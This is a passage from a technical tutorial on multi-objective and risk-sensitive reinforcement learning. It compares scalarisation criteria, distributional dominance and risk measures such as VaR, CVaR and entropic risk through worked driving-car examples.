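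SER fits when many outcomes add up before anyone judges them. Hayes and colleagues compare two regulations for a power plant. If the limit applies to a whole year's emissions, SER is appropriate because a clean day can offset a dirty one. If the regulator fines the plant for every day above the limit, ESR is the better choice because each day is judged separately. The practical guide by Hayes and colleagues makes the same distinction for a commuter, whose employer may accept some late arrivals if the commuter is usually on time, or may fine each one.

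Between these extremes, the answer depends on how many episodes people pool. With the even mixture, a single trip has a 50% chance of making at least 8.5 units. The average of four trips has a 94% chance of reaching 8.5, and the average of twenty has a 99.4% chance. SER is therefore a good approximation for a delivery company that counts its weekly distance, but not for a passenger. The approximation also requires the expected distance to exceed 8.5 by some margin. The one-quarter mixture averages exactly 8.5, so even over thousands of trips it falls short about half the time.

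The same fleet can need both criteria, because its owner may care about total distance over a year while each passenger cares about one train. Decisions that people make only once also call for ESR, however large they are. In another example from *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, a town chooses between a gas plant and battery storage to back up its solar farms. It will build only one, so it cannot count on a good outcome elsewhere to balance a bad one.

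### Judging every time step

A third possibility is to apply the utility function to the reward vector at every step and add up the results:

E[u(r₁) + γu(r₂) + γ²u(r₃) + …]

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call this the returns of scalarised rewards, or RSR. It suits harm that depends on a single moment. In their example, the risk of injury rises more than proportionally with the force of an impact, which means that many light bumps do not add up to one violent crash. The driving reward described earlier that multiplies its terms at each step also works this way. Because u(r) is an ordinary reward, standard algorithms can maximise RSR without changes.

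RSR gives the wrong answer when good and bad steps are supposed to balance. Roijers and colleagues give an example with a Chebyshev utility, a target of (3, 3) and equal weights of one half. If the agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), its total hits the target, so the shortfall is zero. If each step is judged separately, each falls 1.5 short, for a total shortfall of 3. The train requirement makes no sense when applied to each step, since no single step covers 8.5 units.

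Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve several of these timescales at once. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks each day for 30 days, and the tasks expose them to a toxic substance. Experienced workers receive lower doses. Their formula gives these daily doses, apart from some random variation:

| Worker | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
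| Most experienced | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Less experienced | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Least experienced | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The utility falls steeply around a daily dose of 25 and around a monthly total of 400. Only the most experienced worker can do task 1 without exceeding the daily limit, but doing it for 30 days would give that worker a total dose of 525. The employer therefore cannot keep everyone within both limits, and a criterion that covers only one timescale would not reveal the problem.

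Mertens and colleagues trained a different algorithm for each criterion. The RSR agent mostly left the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. The ESR agent moved them around and kept all three near 400 a month, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER agent rotated the two more experienced workers and left the least experienced one with the heaviest exposure. A fourth method, which multiplied the utilities for all three timescales, put the least experienced worker on the worst task even more often.

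These experiments are weaker evidence than the table of doses. They used three seeds, and the differences may come from the algorithms as much as from the criteria. The monthly utility adds up the workers' scores, and a worker at 400 scores 0.5, so a balanced month scores about 1.5. If the least experienced worker does task 1 all month, the other two score almost 1 each, and the total is nearly 2. Monthly totals vary too little for the order of averaging to change this ranking, so the balanced schedule was not the best under ESR either. To protect the least experienced worker, the employer would need a different utility function, such as one that counts only the worst-off worker.

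### Comparing whole return distributions

An engineer often has to find policies before knowing the user's utility function. Under SER, the engineer can safely discard any policy whose average returns another policy dominates, as long as the utility never falls when an objective improves. Under ESR, the same rule would discard Brisk, so the engineer needs to compare the return distributions themselves.

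Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define dominance between return distributions in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. One distribution dominates a different one if its expected utility is at least as high under every non-decreasing utility function, meaning one that never falls when an objective improves. A policy is distributionally Pareto-optimal if no other policy's return distribution dominates its own.

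Hayes and colleagues illustrate the idea with invented ratings for vaccines. Each outcome has a safety rating and an effectiveness rating from 0 to 5, where higher is better. These are three of their five vaccines:

| Vaccine | Outcomes (safety, effectiveness) and probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) 5%; (2, 1) 5%; (3, 2) 10%; (4, 2) 80% | (3.7, 1.85) |
| 3 | (1, 0) 10%; (1, 3) 10%; (3, 4) 20%; (5, 4) 60% | (3.8, 3.5) |
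| 4 | (1, 0) 10%; (2, 1) 40%; (3, 1) 40%; (3, 2) 10% | (2.4, 1.0) |

Vaccine 1 dominates vaccine 4, so a patient who prefers higher ratings has no reason to choose vaccine 4. The worst 10% of outcomes with vaccine 1 are at least as good on both ratings as the worst 10% with vaccine 4. The other 90% of outcomes with vaccine 1 are at least (3, 2), which is the best outcome with vaccine 4.

Vaccine 3 has better averages than vaccine 1 on both ratings, so comparing averages would rule out vaccine 1. But vaccine 3 has a 20% chance of a safety rating of 1, while vaccine 1's safety rating is never below 2. A patient who cannot risk a safety rating below 2 should choose vaccine 1, so neither distribution dominates the other.

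No mixture dominates Brisk, for the same reason. A mixture that did would have to make at least 8.8 units of progress on every trip, so it could use only Fast and Brisk. But any use of Fast would raise the collision rate above 3%.

Checking every possible utility function is impossible, so Hayes and colleagues propose a test based on cumulative probabilities. For each pair of levels, one for each objective, they calculate the probability that an outcome is at or below both. One distribution dominates another if its probability is never higher and is lower for at least one pair. The test matches the definition by Cai and colleagues when there is a single objective, but with two objectives it can discard a policy that some people want.

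Suppose one policy yields (0, 1) or (1, 0) and a second yields (0, 0) or (1, 1), each outcome having probability one half. The test ranks the first policy, which never yields (0, 0), above the second. But for someone who needs both objectives and whose utility is their product, the first policy is always worth 0, while the second is worth 0.5 on average. Hayes and colleagues state the test for all increasing utility functions, but their proof assumes that a gain on one objective never becomes more valuable as the other improves, which is false for the product.

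Comparing distributions also takes more data than comparing averages. Hayes and colleagues' program counts how often each option produces each outcome. With five vaccines and at most four outcomes each, the program needed about 120,000 trials to reliably identify vaccines 1 and 3 as the undominated ones.

Cai and colleagues generate a varied set of increasing utility functions and train one policy for each, which avoids estimating the distributions of all policies. Any policy that is truly best for a strictly increasing utility function is distributionally Pareto-optimal, by an argument like the one for positive weights. The method needs a full training run for each utility function. It also searches a larger set than the usual Pareto front, because the set contains policies like Brisk as well as every policy that is Pareto-optimal on averages.

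### Why the agent must keep track of its progress

Training for ESR raises a difficulty that a weighted sum avoids. Suppose a car has one stretch of its trip left. Driving calmly adds 3 units without any risk of a collision, and hurrying adds 4 units with a 2% risk. With 10 points for reaching 8.5 units and a collision penalty of 100, the expected utilities are:

| Progress so far | Drive calmly | Hurry |
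|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 5.5 | 10 | 8 |

The car should hurry only if it is slightly behind. Two cars in identical traffic should therefore drive differently if only one of them is slightly behind, and a policy that sees only the current traffic cannot do this. The table also shows that strict requirements encourage risk when a trip is about to fall short. If the owner does not want that, the utility should rise gradually around 8.5 instead of jumping.

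Standard algorithms have the same problem. They estimate a state's value as the expected future reward, leaving out the reward already earned because it is the same for every choice the agent has left. Under a non-linear utility, the benefit of 4 more units depends on how many the agent has already earned, so comparing choices requires taking past reward into account.

The remedy is to add the accumulated return z to the state. Cai and colleagues start z at zero and update it at each step with the new reward vector. Without discounting, the agent's scalar reward for a step is

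u(z after the step) − u(z before the step)

Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel and leave u(G) − u(0). Since u(0) is the same for every policy, maximising the expected sum of these rewards maximises E[u(G)]. In the driving example, the agent receives 10 points when its progress reaches 8.5, loses 100 in a collision and otherwise receives nothing.

Cai and colleagues prove that this works, so an engineer can use a standard algorithm such as PPO. With a discount factor, z adds up discounted rewards, and the reward formula divides each difference by γᵗ, where t is the step number. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies rewards by about 7.5 after 200 steps. Other drawbacks are that the state gains one number per objective and that, under a strict requirement, the agent rarely receives a reward it can learn from.

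Under SER, randomising can replace memory. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent arrives in a state having already earned either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can then add (4, 4) or (0, 5). Its utility is the smaller of the two totals. After (5, 0) it should add (0, 5), for a utility of 5, and after (3, 3) it should add (4, 4), for a utility of 7. If both histories are equally likely, an agent with memory averages 6. An agent without memory that chooses by tossing a fair coin has average totals of (6, 6), so it also scores 6 under SER. Under ESR, no agent without memory can average more than 5.5.

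### What a single reward can express

Some researchers argue that a single scalar reward is enough for any task. Roijers and colleagues quote the most direct version of this argument, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The hypothesis is compatible with people having several objectives, but it implies that someone can always convert them into one reward.

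*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies this question for multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. The examples above show two of its limits.

Under ESR, the best action in the coin-toss example depends on whether the agent has already earned (5, 0) or (3, 3). A Markovian reward gives each action the same value after both histories, so it cannot make one action strictly better after (5, 0) and another strictly better after (3, 3). Cai and colleagues prove that adding the accumulated return to the state solves this problem. The reward hypothesis therefore holds for ESR if the engineer may extend the state.

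The limit for SER is more serious, because no scalar reward can reproduce some of its rankings, whatever information the state contains. In the train example, the one-quarter mixture has a utility of 8, while Fast has 5 and Medium has −1. Under any scalar reward, the mixture's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of Fast and Medium, so it cannot exceed both. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Subramani and others that SER can express every ranking of policies that ESR can. ESR cannot express every ranking that SER can, as the train example shows.

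A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the episode is too short. For a single trip, it would be odd to prefer a random choice between Fast and Medium to either car alone. If the owner cares about a year's total, the whole year should count as one episode, with a utility for its final total. The problem then falls under ESR, and a scalar reward exists again. This reply seems sound in principle, but the agent would have to keep track of a year's progress and would learn from only one outcome per year. SER is a practical shortcut for such cases.

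Even where a suitable reward exists, the engineer may not know it in time. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport authority that weighs travel time against pollution and must buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Computing a new plan for each day's price may take too long, so it is better to prepare a set of policies in advance and choose among them. They add that people usually find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to state weights for hypothetical ones.

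The practical guide by Hayes and colleagues cites two studies of a clutch that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined the two goals in a single reward and obtained acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found that some led to better policies. This is only one application, but it shows that a single reward can produce acceptable behaviour even when a better trade-off exists.

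## Choosing a risk measure

At a collision penalty of c = 50, Fast and Medium both have an average return of 7.5, although Fast crashes five times as often. To distinguish them, an engineer can raise the penalty, write down a non-linear utility function, or keep the reward and replace the average with a risk measure. A risk measure is a rule that turns a return distribution into one number that reflects more than the average. Many papers define risk measures for costs, where high is bad. The scores below apply to returns, so higher is better in every row except collisions.

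| Measure at c = 50 | Fast | Brisk | Medium | Cautious | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average return | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 5.95 | 0 |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | −4.4 | 0.03 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Value at risk, 5% level | −40 | 8.8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| CVaR, 5% level | −40 | −21.2 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| CVaR, 1% level | −40 | −41.2 | −42 | 1 | 0 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.1 | −11.2 | −8.1 | −1.1 | 4.6 | 0 |
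| Worst case | −40 | −41.2 | −42 | −44 | 0 |

Each of the five cars comes first or ties for first in at least one row, so the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of weights.

### Event rates

An event rate, such as the collision rate, is the probability that a chosen event happens in an episode. It needs no penalty c, and people outside engineering understand it. However, a collision rate counts a scrape the same as a fatal crash. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) say that limits on such probabilities are suitable for yes/no events like collisions, but not for costs that vary in size, because the probability of exceeding a threshold doesn't depend on how far the cost exceeds it. An engineer can partly fix this by counting several events separately, such as any contact and any contact above a certain speed.

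The event can also be the return reaching a threshold ρ, which has probability P(G ≥ ρ). *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) trains agents to maximise this probability and applies the method to route planning, where a traveller wants the best chance of arriving within a time budget. The ranking depends largely on the threshold. At c = 50, Cautious leads for a threshold of 5, with a 99.9% chance of reaching it. At 7, Cautious never reaches the threshold and Medium leads with 99%. At 8.5, Brisk leads with 97%, and at 9 only Fast ever succeeds. The measure suits tasks with a real deadline or pass mark, but it is a poor choice if someone has to invent the threshold.

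### Variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²]

Engineers usually combine it with the average, as in

E[G] − β Var(G)

where a larger β means more aversion to spread. In the driving example this works reasonably well. At β = 0.1 Medium scores 5.0 and Fast −4.4.

A variance penalty also lowers the score of options with good surprises, so it can rank the worse of two options higher. Suppose an outcome is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. It is never worse than a certain 0. Its average is 1 and its variance is 9, so at β = 1 it scores 1 − 9 = −8, while the certain 0 scores 0. Subtracting the standard deviation, 3, instead of the variance gives −2, which is still below 0.

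Majumdar and Pavone describe the same fault with two robot controllers and four equally likely disturbances. Under the four disturbances, the first controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second controller's cost is never lower than the first's, but it varies less. The average cost plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the second.

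A very dangerous car can also have low variance. If a car crashes on every trip, its return doesn't vary at all. With 10 units of progress and β = 0.1, it scores −40, which is better than the −49.4 for a car that crashes on 95% of its trips.

### What a sensible risk measure should satisfy

To rule out such faults, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties and called a risk measure coherent if it has all four. Majumdar and Pavone explain the properties by imagining an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might incur, and the deposit is the measure of risk.

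- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 100 dollars raises the deposit by 100 dollars.
- Positive homogeneity: if every cost doubles, the deposit doubles, so a change of currency makes no difference.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because both may not fail at once.

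| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variance alone | No | No | No | No |
| Average combined with variance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Value at risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Majumdar and Pavone's table lists the combination of average and variance as not translation invariant. This appears to be a mistake, since adding a constant to the cost shifts the average by that constant and doesn't change the variance. The collision rate is the average of K, which marks whether a trip had a collision, so it is a coherent risk measure when K is the cost. Of the coherence axioms, the probability of missing a return threshold generally satisfies only monotonicity.

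Some of the four properties matter more to an engineer than others. An engineer who uses a measure that breaks monotonicity can end up choosing a car that is worse in every situation. Subadditivity matters most to someone who pools risks, such as an insurer or a fleet owner. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that it applies to low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot that receives one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from a target. The robot can't do these tasks separately, so diversification doesn't apply.

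### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is a quantile of the return distribution:

VaR_α(G) = the smallest z for which P(G ≤ z) ≥ α

The 5% quantile is 8 for Medium, which means that at least 95% of trips return 8 or more. It doesn't measure how bad the remaining trips are. Brisk scores highest of the five cars, at 8.8, because its crashes make up only 3% of trips and all fall below the quantile. Its score would stay at 8.8 even if the collision penalty rose from 50 to a million.

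VaR also breaks subadditivity. Two Brisk cars that drive independently have a 5.9% chance of at least one crash between them, so the 5% VaR of their combined return is 8.8 − 41.2 = −32.4, although their separate VaRs add up to 17.6. VaR is therefore not a coherent measure, although Farhi and *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) both list it as one.

VaR is useful when the requirement is a percentile, as when a courier promises to deliver 95% of orders within an hour and pays the same compensation for every late one. Banks used VaR for market risk until the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced it with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines, according to Majumdar and Pavone.

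### CVaR

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Medium crashes on 1% of its trips, so its worst 5% consists of that 1%, with a return of −42, and another 4% of ordinary trips with a return of 8:

(0.01 × (−42) + 0.04 × 8) / 0.05 = −2

Fast's worst 5% consists entirely of crashes, so it scores −40. For Cautious, crashes fill only a fiftieth of the tail:

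(0.001 × (−44) + 0.049 × 6) / 0.05 = 5

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gave a formula that avoids sorting the episodes. For returns it reads

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − E[(b − G)⁺] / α }

where (b − G)⁺ is the shortfall of the return below a target b, or zero if the return exceeds b. For Medium at the 5% level, three targets give:

- b = 0: the average shortfall is 0.01 × 42 = 0.42, and 0 − 0.42/0.05 = −8.4
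- b = 8: the average shortfall is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and 8 − 0.5/0.05 = −2
- b = 10: the average shortfall is 0.01 × 52 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.5, and 10 − 2.5/0.05 = −40

For Medium, the maximum is −2, at b = 8, which is also its VaR. For Fast, every b from −40 to 10 gives the maximum, −40. The formula is convenient for calculation and is the starting point for most methods that train against CVaR, which the next section covers.

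Some papers define CVaR more simply as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives both this definition and the formula above. The two agree when returns vary continuously, but not when many episodes have the same return. All of Medium's trips return 8 or less, so the simpler definition gives 7.5, the average of all its trips. Averaging only the returns strictly below the VaR gives −42. The correct value, −2, includes only some of the trips that return exactly 8. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended CVaR to such cases, which include any finite list of test results.

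When a car's collision rate p is at most α, its CVaR in the driving example simplifies to

P − (c/α)p

At the 5% level with c = 50, CVaR equals the expected return with a collision penalty of 1,000, so for these cars it has the same effect as a larger penalty. CVaR does more than a larger penalty when bad episodes differ in severity or have several causes.

### The blind spot of CVaR

At the 1% level Fast scores −40 and Medium −42, so the safer car looks slightly worse. Both cars crash on at least 1% of their trips, which means that the worst 1% contains nothing but crashes. When p is at least α, the formula becomes

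P − c

and the collision rate has dropped out. Only progress still separates the cars, so the faster one scores higher. A car that made 10 units of progress and crashed on every trip would also score −40.

| Tail size α | Fast | Medium | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.95 |
| 10% | −15 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 5% | −40 | −2 | 5 |
| 1% | −40 | −42 | 1 |
| 0.1% | −40 | −42 | −44 |

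The scores in each column fall from top to bottom until the tail contains only crashes, then stay constant. An engineer who picks a very small tail to be strict about safety therefore gets a less strict measure. At the 0.1% level, for example, the three moving cars rank in order of speed.

With a larger tail, CVaR still can't distinguish between some crash rates. At the 5% level, it separates Fast from Medium, but not from a car that makes the same progress as Fast and crashes on 8% of its trips. Averaging CVaR over several levels helps in the same limited way. With equal weights on the 1% and 5% levels, Fast scores −40 and Medium −22. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every measure meeting the four requirements above and two more is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The two additional requirements are that the deposit depends only on the distribution of costs and that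 combining costs which always rise and fall together earns no discount.

Any report of results needs the collision rate alongside CVaR, because no tail smaller than 100% removes the problem. The collision rate measures how often bad trips occur, and CVaR their severity.

### Entropic risk and the worst case

Entropic risk weights each return exponentially:

−(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λG)]

The entropic risk measure ranks policies in the same order as the expected scalarised returns of the previous section with the utility −e^(−λG). When λ is close to zero, the score is roughly the average return minus λ/2 times the variance. As λ grows, the score approaches the worst-case return. Increasing a policy's return in some outcomes never lowers this score, but it can lower the average minus the variance.

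A lower collision rate always improves the score, but by less and less. At λ = 1, Fast scores −37.0, Cautious −37.1 and Medium −37.4. Reducing the collision rate by a factor of ten adds only about 2.3 points at this setting, so Fast's 4 extra units of progress outweigh a collision rate 50 times as high as Cautious's. λ is also hard to explain. Panda and colleagues object that it has no direct interpretation in terms of variance and that the exponential can cause numerical problems. For a crash at λ = 1 and c = 50, the calculation includes e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) notes that entropic value at risk, a different measure with a similar name, is coherent.

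The worst case is the lowest return that has any chance of occurring. It ignores how likely that return is. Parked therefore comes first and Cautious last, because Cautious's crash trips have the least progress to offset the penalty. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. They accept the measure for low-level tasks such as following a planned path, where an engineer may know the largest possible disturbance and can design for it.

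### Total return or a single cost

CVaR of the total return lets progress offset collisions, even within the tail. It may also measure something other than safety. If c were only 5, a Fast trip with a crash would return 5, while a trip that covered 2 units in a traffic jam would return 2. The tail would then fill with traffic jams instead of crashes.

The engineer can instead apply the risk measure to one cost. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) maximise the expected reward while limiting the CVaR of a separate safety cost. One of their test tasks is a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route has a lower average cost, but its cost occasionally far exceeds the limit, while the long route has a fixed, acceptable cost. The short route satisfies a limit on the average cost but can violate a limit on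 the CVaR.

When the cost is either 0 or 1, averaging it over the worst 5% of trips gives no more information than an event rate. The worst 5% of Medium's trips average 0.2 collisions because one in five of them is a crash. Limiting this average to 0.2 is the same as limiting the collision rate to 1%. The method is more useful when the cost reflects repair bills or impact speed.

Measuring the tail of each objective and then adding the results gives yet another answer. The car that hurries on half its trips covers 12 units with a 9% chance of a crash on those trips, and 8 units with a 1% chance on the rest. Its worst 5% of trips for progress average 8 units, and its worst 5% for collisions are all crashes, so the sum is 8 − 50 = −42. But most crashes happen on hurried trips, which cover 12 units, so the CVaR of the return itself is −38.4. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based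 risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, combine the objectives first if every run has to go well, and measure each objective's risk first if only the aggregate matters, much as one chooses between ESR and SER.

### Discounted or undiscounted totals

Discounting changes which episodes belong to the tail. For the 200-step Fast trip from earlier, with γ = 0.99, a crash on the last step gives a discounted return of −2.44, and a crash on the first step gives −45.67. If half of Fast's crashes come on the first step and half on the last, the worst 2.5% of trips by discounted return are all first-step crashes. Without discounting, both crashes return −40. Someone hit on the last step is hurt as badly as someone hit on the first, which is one more reason to judge finished policies by undiscounted totals.

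### Whole episodes or single steps

All the scores so far apply the measure once, to the return of the whole episode. Researchers call this static risk. The alternative, nested or dynamic risk, applies a measure ρ at every step to the scores of the possible next states:

ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃ + …)))

Nesting is used because static CVaR can make an agent abandon its plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a small example with α = 10%. An agent starts with a 90% chance of earning 2 and a 10% chance of landing in state B. In B it can take a sure 0, or gamble on a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. From the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are those that pass through B. They average 0.7 with the gamble and 0 without it, so the agent plans to gamble. Once in B, it evaluates the worst 10% of outcomes from there, which is −2 for the gamble, and takes the sure 0 instead.

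An agent can avoid this conflict by committing to its original plan. In effect, it then uses α = 100% in B, because the whole of B already belongs to the original tail. A nested measure also avoids the conflict, because each decision takes later evaluations into account. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the best policy under a nested measure needs only the current state, but the scores are harder to interpret and can be much more conservative.

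Gagne and Dayan show how extreme this can become by adding a chain of unlikely events after B that ends in −5, where each link has a 10% chance. From the start, the chance of reaching −5 is one in ten thousand. But at each link, the worst 10% of outcomes consists entirely of moving to the next link, so nested CVaR values the start as if −5 were certain. The agent therefore prefers to take a certain loss of 4 at the outset.

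They also compare three agents in a grid with a lava pit along the bottom. Reaching the goal on the right gives a reward of 3, quitting on the left gives −2, and falling into the lava gives −15. Moves to the right are twice as likely to slip downwards. At α = 18%, the agent that keeps to its plan always heads for the goal, even right beside the lava. The agent that reapplies CVaR in each state sets off for the goal but tries to quit after slipping, and the nested agent quits immediately.

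Nested CVaR can also be more lenient than static CVaR. Suppose Fast's 5% risk is spread evenly over 200 steps. The chance of a crash at any one step is then about 0.026%, too small to fill a 5% tail, and Fast's nested score is −22 rather than −40. At the 1% level, the nested scores are −39.7 for Fast and −23.7 for Medium, so Medium, the safer car, wins, whereas Fast wins under static CVaR. But if each car faced its whole risk at a single junction, the nested scores would again be −40 for Fast and −42 for Medium.

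The nested score therefore depends on when the risk occurs as well as its size. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives a task in which two policies have the same distribution of total reward, and so the same static CVaR of 0.41, but nested CVaRs of 0.33 and 0.36. Static CVaR is easier to defend for reporting the risk of a finished car, because "the average of the worst 5% of trips" describes something that passengers experience. Entropic risk avoids the choice when there is no discounting, because its nested and static versions are then equal, since the exponential of a sum is a product.

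Tasks that never end have no episodes to rank. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the tail of the per-step cost distribution instead.

If Fast drove continuously and crashed once every 4,000 steps, crashes would make up only one fortieth of the worst 1% of steps. The worst 1% of steps is therefore quite different from the worst 1% of trips.

### The size of the tail and the two meanings of α

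CVaR averages the worst fraction α of outcomes, ranging from the worst case at α = 0 to the average of all outcomes at α = 1 (*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, 2025). For the cars, a sensible α is above the highest collision rate among the serious candidates, so that the score still changes when crashes become rarer. Smaller values of α also require many more test episodes, a problem covered in the section on rare failures.

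Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from the way people judge risks. Gagne and Dayan fitted CVaR to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage game. CVaR described the choices of about 40% of them better than the plain average did, and many of those people had an α below 0.2. But the stakes were tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how much risk of injury people accept.

The meaning of α varies between papers. Many use it for the probability in the tail, so that a strict setting is 0.05, while others use it for the probability outside the tail, so that the same setting is 0.95. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) and Tu and colleagues follow the second convention. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) also follow it in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile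 Regression*, but they call the number β and describe values of 0.9 and above as risk-averse. McCarthy and colleagues use α for the tail probability in one equation and for its complement in another.

The formula is a better guide to the meaning of α than the name a paper gives it. Muni and colleagues, for example, call α a confidence level, although it is the size of their tail. If the formula divides by α, then α is the size of the tail, and if it divides by 1 − α, the tail has size 1 − α. The measure equals the average at α = 1 under the first convention and at α = 0 under the second, which gives another way to check.

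A short test shows how a software function defines the level. For 95 returns of 10 and 5 returns of −40, with the level set to 0.05, the function gives −40 if the level is the size of the tail and about 7.4 if it is one minus that size. Confusing the two definitions would make Fast's result almost as high as its average return.

### Variance or the tail

Panda and colleagues defend variance for manufacturing because engineers there want a single parameter they can interpret, and variance corresponds directly to process variability, which they already monitor. In a case study on superconducting wire, Panda and colleagues report that their variance penalty reduced the variability of the critical current by 74%. Those who prefer tail measures, such as Majumdar and Pavone, argue that variance is not a rational basis for decisions about safety because it can favour a policy that is worse in every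 situation.

For some distributions, the choice of risk measure makes no difference. In their 2002 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that minimising variance, VaR or CVaR gives the same result when outcomes are normally distributed. This is because, for a given average, a normal distribution with a larger spread also has a worse tail. The worst 5% of its outcomes average about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. Returns with rare crashes are far from normal. For Fast, the 2.06 rule would give a CVaR of −15, but the true value is −40.

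Variance does respond to differences in crash severity that CVaR can miss. A car could have Medium's progress and collision rate but receive a penalty of 5 for nine crashes out of ten and 455 for the tenth. The average penalty per crash would still be 50, so this car would match Medium on average return and on CVaR at the 5% and 1% levels. Its variance would be 207, against 25 for Medium. CVaR at the 0.1% level also separates them, at −447 against −42, but an engineer would have to think to check that far into the tail.

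The two sides mostly address different problems. In a factory, a product that deviates from its target in either direction may be faulty, so variance measures the harm directly, provided the engineer applies it to the physical quantity rather than to the reward. For the cars, variance would also penalize unexpectedly good progress, which harms nobody, so the collision rate together with the CVaR of a cost that reflects severity is the better choice.

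## Training a policy to avoid its worst outcomes

An engineer can compute a trained car's CVaR by sorting the returns from its trips and averaging the lowest ones. Training a car to raise its CVaR is harder, because most learning algorithms compute the value of a trip one step at a time.

This works for the average return because the expected return from a state is the expected next reward plus the expected return from whatever state comes next. The CVaR of a whole episode follows no such rule, because whether a trip belongs to the worst 5% depends on the whole trip and on how other trips turn out. An agent that took the worst 5% separately in every state would instead optimise the nested measure from the previous section.

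### Adding a running target to the state

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which takes the highest value of b − E[(b − G)⁺]/α over all targets b, offers a way around this problem. For a fixed b, the policy affects only the average shortfall below b, E[(b − G)⁺]. Minimising that shortfall means maximising expected scalarised returns with the utility −(b − G)⁺, so, as before, the state has to include the reward collected so far on the trip.

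Muni and colleagues trace this approach to Bäuerle and Ott, who added a running threshold, m, to the state in 2011. This threshold is the return still needed to reach the target. It starts at b, and each reward r changes it to m − r, or to (m − r)/γ with discounting.

Suppose b is 8 and one stretch of the trip remains. Driving calmly adds 3 units. Hurrying adds 4, with a 1% risk of a crash that subtracts 50.

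| Earned so far | Still missing | Average shortfall if calm | Average shortfall if hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.50 |

The car that needs 3 more units should drive calmly, because progress beyond the target has no value and only the crash matters. The other two should hurry, because they are certain to miss the target if they drive calmly, and hurrying earns more on average (3.5 units against 3).

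The engineer still has to find the best b, but this requires no extra training because one table of values can cover every starting target, and therefore every tail size α.

The drawback of Bäuerle and Ott's version is that the agent receives nothing until the episode ends, when it receives −(b − G)⁺. After a 200-step trip, it has to work out from that one number which actions mattered. Tasks that never end have a worse problem. Muni and colleagues prove that the only bounded value function that satisfies the step-by-step equation is zero everywhere, so it cannot guide any choice.

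Their 2026 reformulation gives the agent a reward at every step for reducing the shortfall:

m⁺ − (m − r)⁺

where m⁺ is m if positive and zero otherwise. With a target of 8, a Fast trip that earns 0.05 per step receives 0.05 for each of the first 160 steps and nothing for the last 40. A crash at the very end then costs 48 rather than 50, because the 2 surplus units absorb part of it. The best policies stay the same, and the equation now has a single, informative solution among bounded functions.

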